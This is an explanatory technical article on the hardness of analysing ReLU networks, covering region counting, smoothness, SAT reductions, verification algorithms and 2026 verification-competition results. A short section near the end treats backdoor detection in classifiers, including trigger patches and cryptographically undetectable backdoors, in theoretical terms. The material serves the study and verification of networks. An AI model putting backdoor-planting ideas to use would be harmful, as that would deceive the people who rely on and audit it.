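| Open connected region | a largest possible connected open set on which the function is affine | 1 | 2 |
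| Closed connected region | the same for closed, full-dimensional sets | 1 | 2 |
| Affine region | a largest possible full-dimensional set on which one affine formula holds, connected or not | 1 | 2 |

N has three activation regions because neither ReLU is positive at x = 0, which makes that point its own region. The two kinds of activation region depend on how the network is written, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. For any network, the count never increases from one row of the table to the next.

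The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) shows how affine regions differ from connected ones. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays at 0. The two flat parts have the same formula, so they form one affine region but two connected regions. With two inputs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is 0 on two opposite quarters of the plane that touch only at the origin. Together the quarters form a connected closed set because they share the origin, but no connected open set on which the function is 0 can include points from both.

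These differences have led to mistakes. Wang's 2022 algorithm was meant to find closed connected regions, but Stargalla and colleagues show that it can miss parts of them. They also show that, with a small change, it counts open connected regions instead. Their own conference paper contained a false lemma about open connected regions, which ChatGPT pointed out while they were proofreading the extended version.

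The four definitions based on the function agree on smoothness, since each gives one region exactly when the function is affine. Counting activation regions does not work here, because N has more than one even when c = −1 and N(x) = x.

### A fast test for one hidden layer

A hidden layer is a layer of nodes between the input and the output, and N has one hidden layer with two nodes. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU acts on a weighted sum of the inputs, so ReLU(w·x + b) bends only where w·x + b = 0. With one input this set is a point, with two it is a line, and in general it is a hyperplane. Near a typical point of that hyperplane, every node with a different hyperplane is affine, so only nodes with the same hyperplane can cancel the bend.

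Stargalla and colleagues turn this into a test that takes polynomial time:

1. Ignore every node whose input weights are all zero, since it only adds a constant.
2. Group the remaining nodes by hyperplane. Two nodes belong together if one's weights (w, b) are a nonzero multiple of the other's.
3. In each group, choose one node as the reference and write every node's weights as k times the reference's. Add up v·|k| over the group, where v is the node's output weight. The sum measures how much the slope changes across the hyperplane.
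4. The network is affine exactly when all these sums are zero.

Both nodes of N bend at x = 0. With the node for x as the reference, k is 1 for that node and −1 for the other. The sum is 1·|1| + c·|−1| = 1 + c, which is zero only when c = −1. The test therefore detects the cancellation that the composition check missed.

If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, two nodes share a hyperplane with probability zero, so a single node with a nonzero output weight is enough to prove that the network has a kink.

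### Turning a logical formula into a network

A second hidden layer can apply ReLU to the output g(x) of a network with one hidden layer. If g is never positive, ReLU(g(x)) is 0 everywhere and all the kinks in g disappear. Deciding whether any kinks remain therefore requires finding out whether g is positive anywhere. This is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, so no fast method is likely to work for every network.

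A formula in this problem has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or not-b". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes all m clauses true. Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, even if every clause has only three terms.

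Wurm, in the September 2026 preprint on security properties, builds a ReLU network M that counts how many clauses hold. It has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but any real number is allowed. For a variable a with input x, the network computes one value for "a" and one for "not-a":

- A = 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 up to x = ½, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there;
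- A′ = 2·ReLU(½ − x) − 2·ReLU(−x), which is 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = ½ and stays there.

For each clause, the network adds the values of the clause's terms to get s, then computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. M is the sum of these capped values over all clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, the capped value is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if not, so M is the number of clauses that hold.

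Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise M above the best count. To see why, we round each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If "a" is false after rounding, then x was at most ½ and A was 0. If "not-a" is false after rounding, then x was above ½ and A′ was 0. So a clause that fails after rounding had the value 0 before rounding, and every other clause had a value of at most 1. M at the original input is therefore at most the number of clauses that hold after rounding.

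Now apply one more ReLU:

F = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every choice violates at least one clause, so M never exceeds m − 1 and F is 0 everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, F is 1 at any satisfying choice. F is 0 when every input is ½, because all the values A and A′ are 0 there, and so is M. So F isn't constant, but it stays between 0 and 1 for all inputs. A non-constant affine function on the whole space is unbounded, so F isn't affine and must have a kink.

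Take the formula (a or b) and (not-a or b), which is true whenever b is. Let x be the input for a and y the input for b.

| x (a) | y (b) | Value of "a or b" | Value of "not-a or b" | M | F = ReLU(M − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When x is fixed at 0, the second clause always has the value 1, so F equals the value for "b". As y increases, F stays at 0 until y = ½, rises with slope 2 to reach 1 at y = 1, and then stays at 1. F therefore has kinks at y = ½ and y = 1.

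The formula "a and not-a" has two clauses of one term each and is unsatisfiable. Here M = A + A′, which is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = ½, rises back to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. M has three kinks but never exceeds 1, so the last ReLU, F = ReLU(M − 1), outputs 0 for every x and removes all three kinks.

These formulas are small enough to solve by eye, but the construction works for any formula and is quick. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, F needs about 1,200 nodes, while the variables have about 10³⁰ possible truth assignments. A fast algorithm for deciding smoothness could solve satisfiability quickly by building F and checking whether it is smooth, so deciding smoothness is at least as hard as satisfiability.

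### Two hidden layers are enough

F has three layers of ReLUs: one for the terms, one for the clauses and the last ReLU. Stargalla and colleagues need only two. They use x itself as the value of "a" and 1 − x as the value of "not-a", and compute

f = ReLU(ε − D − P), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

P adds up ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses, where s is the sum of a clause's values, so it penalizes clauses whose values total less than 1. D adds up the distance from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1.

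D is needed because P can be 0 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the clauses (a or b), (not-a or b), (a or not-b) and (not-a or not-b) can't all hold, but if both inputs are ½, every s is 1 and P is 0. D makes f zero unless every input is within ε of 0 or 1. Near a choice for which some clause fails, each of that clause's terms is at most ε. A clause has at most n terms, so s is at most nε and P is at least 1 − nε = ε, which makes f zero there too. At a satisfying choice, D and P are both 0 and f = ε. Hence f is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise it has a kink.

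Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard with two hidden layers, and Stargalla and colleagues extend this to any larger fixed number of hidden layers. Wang's earlier proof needed the number of layers to grow with the number of inputs. The problem is also in NP, because two sets of positive ReLUs prove that there is a kink if their regions are full-dimensional and have different affine formulas. Deciding whether a network is smooth is the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is co-NP-complete.

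Random testing would almost never find such a kink. Suppose a formula with 20 variables has one satisfying assignment. Then f is positive only in a small cube with sides of at most 1/21 near one corner of the unit cube, and is 0 everywhere else. A random input from the unit cube lands in the small cube less than once in 10²⁶ tries.

### Counting the regions

Counting regions is hard even with one hidden layer, although the fast test can tell whether such a network has more than one region. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

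Their proof connects regions with graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The network has one input for each point of the graph and one ReLU for each edge. For a triangle, it can be

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

The slope changes whenever two inputs swap order, so there are six linear regions, one for each ordering of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each region corresponds to a way of directing the edges of a triangle without creating a cycle. There are eight ways to direct the edges, and two of them create a cycle, which leaves six. Nati Linial had already proved that counting these acyclic orientations is #P-hard for graphs in general.

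Even approximating the number of regions is hard in deeper networks. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with three hidden layers that has one region if a formula in n variables is unsatisfiable and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it is satisfiable. For 20 variables, the counts are 1 and at least 1,048,577, so even an estimate correct to within a factor of a million would show whether the formula is satisfiable. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count well.

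Algorithms exist that list every region, but they can take exponential time. A computer can count activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions using polynomial memory. For convex regions, Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite algorithm exists, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space.

### Other questions on the same scale

Many other questions about ReLU networks have a similar difficulty, because researchers can build them from networks like F.

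| Question | Form | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can some allowed input give an output in a stated set? | some input | NP-complete |
| Does every allowed input give an output within stated limits? | every input | co-NP-complete |
| Is the network smooth? | every input | in P with one hidden layer; co-NP-complete with two or more |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | every input | in P with one hidden layer; co-NP-complete with two or more |
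| Is the output monotone in a given input? | every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Is the Lipschitz constant at least L? | some pair of inputs | NP-hard with one hidden layer |
| What is the Lipschitz constant, to within a constant factor? | estimate | NP-hard with two hidden layers |
| Does some patch force a chosen label on every input? | some patch, every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can some weights within stated ranges cause a bad output? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |

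Reachability is the question of whether any allowed input produces an output in a stated set. Wurm credits Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021) with studying its complexity for ReLU networks.

Two networks compute the same function if their difference, which is also a ReLU network, is zero everywhere. With one hidden layer, the fast test shows whether the difference is affine, and if it is, a few evaluations show whether it is zero. With more layers, checking whether F equals the zero network would decide whether its formula is satisfiable. For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and considers ReLU(F − t). This output stays at 0 where F is 0, and falls from F to 0 as t increases where F is positive. The network is therefore monotone in t, meaning it never decreases as t increases, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

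The Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate for a similar reason. The two-layer network f is either zero everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, or not constant, with a positive one. An estimate within any constant factor of the true value would be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would decide satisfiability. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, for many ways of measuring distance. It also shows that an algorithm can compute the constant in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each input and the network is "input convex", meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

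Limiting the question to the neighbourhood of one input x₀ puts it in co-NP. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, considers whether the output at every x near x₀ differs from the output at x₀ by at most L times the distance between x and x₀. If the answer is "no", a short proof can list which ReLUs are positive at some violating input and which condition that input violates. Checking the proof then means solving a system of linear inequalities, which computers can do quickly. The argument requires distance to be the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate differences, since Euclidean distance would add a condition that isn't linear.

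#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, a small patch of fixed pixels might make a classifier label every picture as "cat". Detecting one means deciding whether *some* patch works for *every* picture. This combination puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP.

Wurm proves that it is among the hardest problems in that class if each patch value comes from a finite list. The proof again uses M, with some of the variables as the patch and the rest as the picture. The patch works if the formula is false for every setting of the other variables. Polynomially many calls to a perfect verifier for output limits would not be enough to decide this, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

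Restricting inputs to a finite list of values can change the answer. The clause "u or not-u" holds whether u is true or false, but an input of ½ gives both terms the value 0, so a search over all real numbers would report a patch that no permitted values can produce. Wurm suggests that this could help explain why search methods that treat pixels as continuous report triggers nobody planted, but this is only a hypothesis. The exact difficulty of the continuous problem is unknown.

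Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

#### Uncertain weights

Questions about uncertain weights are probably harder still, because they involve products of unknowns. They belong to the class ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

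In Wurm's proof, the difficulty comes from equations of the form p·q = 1, which the network expresses by using the same uncertain weight in two places. In the first, the weight multiplies a node with value p, and the result must be 1. In the second, the weight's value is copied to an output, so that another condition can require it to equal q. Chains of such equations can describe very complicated systems. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the permitted range of each weight shrinks as the network grows, so tighter manufacturing tolerances for a chip that stores weights imprecisely would not make the problem easy. Wurm doesn't know how hard the problem is if only one weight is uncertain.

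Some smoothness questions also involve choosing a weight, such as whether there is a c between −2 and 0 for which N is smooth. The same c must work for every input, and the answer is c = −1. Wurm places such questions, which arise in repairing faulty networks, at most one level above ∃ℝ, but has not proved that they are as hard as every problem at that level.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function makes the network smooth for every choice of weights, but it can make other questions harder. With the usual S-shaped functions, deciding whether the network is monotone is at least as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ with its "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

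### Does it help to have few inputs?

The network f needs one input for each variable, so hard formulas lead to networks with many inputs. Networks with two or three inputs might be easier to check. In a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n nodes each, the number of linear regions grows at most like n^(hd). For fixed d and h, an algorithm can therefore list the regions and check each one in polynomial time.

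But the bound n^(hd) grows quickly with the number of inputs, d. For one hidden layer of 100 nodes, it is 10,000 with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten. A running time like 2ᵈ·n³ would be much better, at about a billion for ten inputs. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this, where d affects a separate factor but not the power of n.

Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists for several of these problems. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for fixed-parameter algorithms. Computing the Lipschitz constant is also W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it is W[1]-hard for networks with two. Stargalla and colleagues note that these results imply that counting the regions of networks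 with two or more hidden layers is W[1]-hard too, under the four definitions based on the function.

The proof starts from a graph whose points have k colours. The task is to find k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues translate this into a network with one input for each colour, rather than one for each point. They give every point its own whole number, and setting an input to that number selects the point. The numbers come from a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies the pair of points, so the network can raise its output for exactly the pairs that an edge joins. Its maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required points exist and at least 1 lower if they don't.

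Listing all the regions is close to the best possible method under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that satisfiability with three terms per clause takes exponential time in the number of variables.

Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces each time, so 30 layers with two nodes each give about a billion pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a one-input network is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

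Some questions are easier when the input dimension d is small. An earlier algorithm by Froese and others decides whether a single layer of ReLUs ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the number of nodes, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. With more hidden layers, this problem also becomes W[1]-hard or worse.

### Hard networks and trained networks

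Unless P = NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard question fails on some networks, but those may be networks that nobody would train. Smoothness over the whole input space is usually easy to decide for trained ReLU networks. A network that has learned anything an affine function can't express has a kink, which can be proved by finding two inputs where the output at their midpoint isn't the average of their outputs. The hard cases are networks that look affine in every test but may have a tiny bump somewhere.

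A more practical question is whether a network is smooth within a small box, such as all pictures that differ slightly from a given one. This is also co-NP-complete in the worst case, because F either is zero throughout the unit cube or has a kink inside it. Trained networks may be easier to check. Stargalla and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks have fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, and suggest that faster counting algorithms might use this.

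The difficulty of N depends on an exact coincidence between weights, which we might not expect in real networks. A random change to c almost certainly creates a kink if there wasn't one before. But Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that checking limits on the output can remain hard after random changes to the weights, assuming that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP with a small chance of error. An adversary chooses a network, and then random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 changes every weight. A verifier must decide whether the changed network's output stays below a limit for all inputs between 0 and 1. Under the assumption, no sound and complete verifier can do this in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network the adversary might choose.

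The network M would not be enough for this proof because its maximum is m for a satisfiable formula and can be m − 1 for an unsatisfiable one, and noise in thousands of weights could hide a difference of 1. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold at once from formulas in which at most 90% can. A network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause turns these cases into maximum outputs of m/3 and at most 0.3m. The gap is at least m/30, so it grows with m. The total effect of the noise also grows, but more slowly than the gap, and the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

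Exact coincidences therefore aren't the only reason output limits are hard to verify. But the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

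## How do verification tools prove a property from the weights?

The easiest way to check a network is to run it on many inputs, but a network that passes a huge number of tests can still have faults. If it fails on a share p of the inputs that some random process generates, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). When p = 3/n, the bound is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failing share is below about 3/n. After a million such tests, the network could still fail on about three inputs in a million, which could mean 3,000 failures a day for a service with a billion daily requests.

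The conclusion also holds only for inputs drawn from the process that generated the tests, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. For example, random tests would almost never find the tiny region where the two-layer network f from the satisfiability proof is positive, but anyone who knows a satisfying assignment can reach it with a single query.

Testers can search for violations instead of sampling blindly. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation, while keeping the input within the permitted domain. Such searches can miss violations too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which contain counterexamples designed to evade gradient search. A simple tool that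 relies on projected gradient descent found none, while the tool that won the competition found 45.

Another entrant, SobolBox, samples evenly spread inputs and searches near the most promising ones for the network's highest and lowest outputs. It reports that a property holds if no output in that range would violate it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. In one set of 21 problems, SobolBox gave two wrong answers.

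### Calculating with whole intervals

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by calculating with sets of numbers instead of single numbers. Let c = 1, so that N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The task is to prove that N(x) is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

Interval arithmetic keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each node:

1. The input x is in [−1, 1], so −x is also in [−1, 1].
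2. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to the two ends. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each in [0, 1].
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts N(x) in [0, 2].

In a general weighted sum, the upper bound uses the upper end of an input's interval if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. Each interval contains every value that its node can take, so the method is sound. It takes little more computation than running the network twice. But the bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, because step 3 allows x and −x to both be 1, which is impossible. In a deep network, the excess from one layer widens the intervals in the next. Albarghouthi warns that methods of this kind, known as abstract interpretation, can make "stupid mistakes", but reports that they work well in practice.

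Splitting the domain at x = 0 fixes the problem here. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so their sum is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover the domain, which completes the proof.

### Bounding with straight lines

The same bound is possible without a split if the verifier remembers how each node depends on x. The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so between any two of its points it lies on or below the straight line that joins them. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) gives

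ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For N, both nodes have l = −1 and u = 1, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The right-hand sides add up to exactly 1 because the two terms in x cancel.

A lower bound can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is always at least αz. Suppose we want to prove that N(x) is never negative. Setting α = 1 for the first node and α = 0 for the second gives N(x) ≥ x, which can be as low as −1. Using the same α for both nodes makes the terms cancel and gives N(x) ≥ 0, which proves the property. Since every choice of α in this range gives a valid bound, a program can adjust the slopes to search for the best one. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent, which is like the gradient descent used to train networks but maximizes a value instead of minimizing it.

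For a deeper network, the verifier uses linear bound propagation. It starts at the output and replaces each ReLU in the last layer with a suitable line. It then substitutes the formulas for that layer's inputs and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear bound, whose largest value over a box is easy to find by choosing one end of the range for each input. Each line depends on its node's l and u, which the verifier computes in the same way, starting with the first layer.

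Some tools use zonotopes, which keep track of dependence in another way. A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a weighted sum of generators, where each weight ranges over [−1, 1]. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that linear layers map zonotopes exactly, and that the verifier encloses a nonlinear function in a line plus an error interval. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) exceeds x/2 by between 0 and ½, so ReLU(x) = x/2 + ¼ ± ¼. Similarly, ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + ¼ ± ¼. When the two are added, the x/2 terms cancel, leaving ½ ± ¼ ± ¼, which is the exact range [0, 1].

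### When one pass isn't enough

These bounds do well on |x|, but they fail on the question of whether N is smooth. When c = −1, N(x) = x and the kinks cancel. To prove this on [−1, 1], a verifier has to show that N(x) − x is never positive and never negative. Take the first half:

N(x) − x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is 0 everywhere, but verification tools can compute a looser upper bound for it. For x in [−1, 1], linear relaxation replaces ReLU(x) with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) with a lower line, −αx, where α is between 0 and 1. The resulting upper bound on f is ½ + (α − ½)x. The best choice is α = ½, which gives a bound of ½. Zonotopes also give ½, and intervals give 2.

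Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so N(x) − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so N(x) − x is again 0. Exact methods go through such cases systematically.

One method uses satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The verifier writes a formula that combines the conditions for every node with the opposite of the property, here h₁ − h₂ − x > 0, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property is true. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, works this way. It chooses a case for each ReLU, such as "positive" for both, and checks whether the resulting inequalities are compatible. For N, these are incompatible because x and −x can't both be positive. The solver records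 this conflict and skips every later combination that contains it, which can eliminate a vast number of combinations in a large network.

Mixed-integer programming replaces the logical "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ a and h ≤ x + 1 − a.

If a = 1, the conditions force h = x, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. A solver can then maximise the output subject to these conditions. It usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. Adding the last two conditions then eliminates a and gives 2h ≤ x + 1, the upper line from before. So dropping the requirement that a be a whole number turns the exact encoding into the linear bounds.

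### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine cheap bounds with case splits in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current domain. If they prove the property there, this part is finished.
2. Search for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the domain into two parts and repeat the procedure on each.

A tool can split the range of an input or split on whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs. For a small colour picture with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so tools usually split on ReLUs instead. Many ReLUs need no split because the computed range of their input doesn't cross zero. The others are called unstable, and k of them can lead to 2ᵏ cases. Splitting on ReLUs is complete because, once the tool has fixed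 every unstable ReLU, the network is affine on the remaining region and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, gives an exact answer.

Splitting the input range and bounding each piece with interval arithmetic may never finish a proof. For N(x) − x with c = −1, the upper bound on a piece of width w is always w. Splitting [−1, 1] into two thousand pieces of width 0.001 proves that N(x) − x is at most 0.001 there, but no finite number of pieces proves that it is at most 0.

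| Method | Upper bound on \|x\| (true maximum 1) | Upper bound on N(x) − x with c = −1 (true maximum 0) | Complete for ReLU networks? | Where the time goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | no | one pass through the network |
| Linear bounds | 1 | ½ | no | bounds for each layer, and choosing slopes |
| SMT | 1 | 0 | yes | combinations of ReLU cases |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1 | 0 | yes | combinations of 0–1 values |
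| Branch and bound on ReLUs | 1 | 0 | yes | the number of parts after splitting |

All five methods are sound if the program has no errors and computes exactly. Complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case, as we would expect for an NP-hard problem. They can also be slow in practice. In an experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, a researcher used α,β-CROWN to check 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. After 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 properties were still undecided. For one network, 14% were undecided.

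Verification time also depends on how a network represents its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Albarghouthi describes theoretical work showing that a given function can be approximated by a network for which even interval arithmetic gives good bounds, but that network may be exponentially large.

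### The state of the tools

Ladner and colleagues' competition ran for the seventh time in 2026, and the organisers presented the results in July. It included 13 tools, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All tools run on cloud computers of equal cost, and the time limits within one set of problems normally add up to at most six hours.

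A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The best tool on each set of problems gets 100, and the others get proportional scores. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in one set but scored zero on it because 86 of its answers were marked wrong, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

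The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400. It comes from a group of universities led by the University of Illinois, and combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck followed with 2,279 points, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The results list no wrong answers for Vibecheck in the main track.

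Of the 3,373 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%), left 208 (6%) open and answered one incorrectly. A minimal baseline tool that uses linear bounds without splitting proved only 544. These shares depend heavily on the choice of problems, since nearly a third came from a single set about short sentences. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the winner, on some of the sets.

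| Set | Weights per network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU, encoded logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | about 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
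| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, larger pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on when to turn and which researchers have used as a test since 2017. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking at most 116 seconds on each.

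The SAT ReLU set contains networks built from logical formulas, much like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 problems, so formulas with up to 100 variables are no longer a serious obstacle for them. Two other tools found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but couldn't verify any of the 50 unsatisfiable cases. A tool that is good at finding counterexamples may therefore be poor at proving that there are none.

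The scores are weaker evidence of soundness than they may seem, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claim that a property is true unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in the ViT set, 77 more than the winner. But the set's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Since ACT also gave wrong answers on other sets, its ViT result is not good evidence that all 200 properties are true.

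### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, over a thousand times as many. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

Comparing only the number of weights understates the gap, because each VGG16 property covers only small changes to one picture, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's ViT networks have only two or three layers, use a simpler normalisation than usual, and classify about 60% of pictures correctly. The winning tool still left 77 of the 200 properties unresolved.

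Researchers have begun to bound parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests several methods on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. It uses 480 queries about attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. In the first layer, for one size of input change, intervals certified 8.5% of the queries and a basic form of linear bound propagation certified 0.2%, although linear bounds do better than intervals on small models. In the second layer, for very small changes, a refined kind of zonotope certified 47.9% of one type of query, compared with 0.2% for linear bounds. This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and certifying a fact about attention in the first two does not establish much about the text that the model produces.

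*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers for large networks usually trade completeness for speed. They can therefore still produce sound answers for larger networks, but they return "unknown" more often.

### Properties that involve several networks

The file format used to state properties has limited what tools can prove. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property, and the verifier tries to find one or prove that none exists. Version 1.0 allows only one network, with one input list and one output list. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit and adds an official grammar. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, and different tools came to accept incompatible files as a result.

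In the new format, a property can use several copies of the same network, which makes monotonicity easy to state. A counterexample is a pair of inputs with x ≤ y and N(x) > N(y). For c = 1, the pair x = −1 and y = 0 is a counterexample, because N(−1) = 1 and N(0) = 0. With version 1.0, researchers first had to merge the copies into one large network, so they verified a different file from the one in use. The tool also couldn't reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

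A property can also compare two networks that have the same architecture but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. If we change c from −1 to −0.99, the output on [−1, 1] changes by at most 0.01, and a verifier could prove this from the two files. The 2026 competition included 50 comparisons between pairs of ACAS Xu networks. The winner proved 46 and refuted four. It also found counterexamples in all 50 problems about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone.

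The format can even express the question of whether a ReLU network is smooth. A smooth ReLU network is affine, so its output at the midpoint of two inputs is always the average of the outputs at the ends. With three copies of the network, a counterexample consists of inputs x, y and m such that

2m = x + y and 2N(m) ≠ N(x) + N(y).

If no such inputs exist in a box, the network is affine there. The inputs −1, 1 and 0 are a counterexample when c = 1, but there is no counterexample when c = −1. This query is meaningful only for real numbers, because rounding can break the equality. Roy and colleagues require each file to state its number type, and they also show how to interpret a query over the reals.

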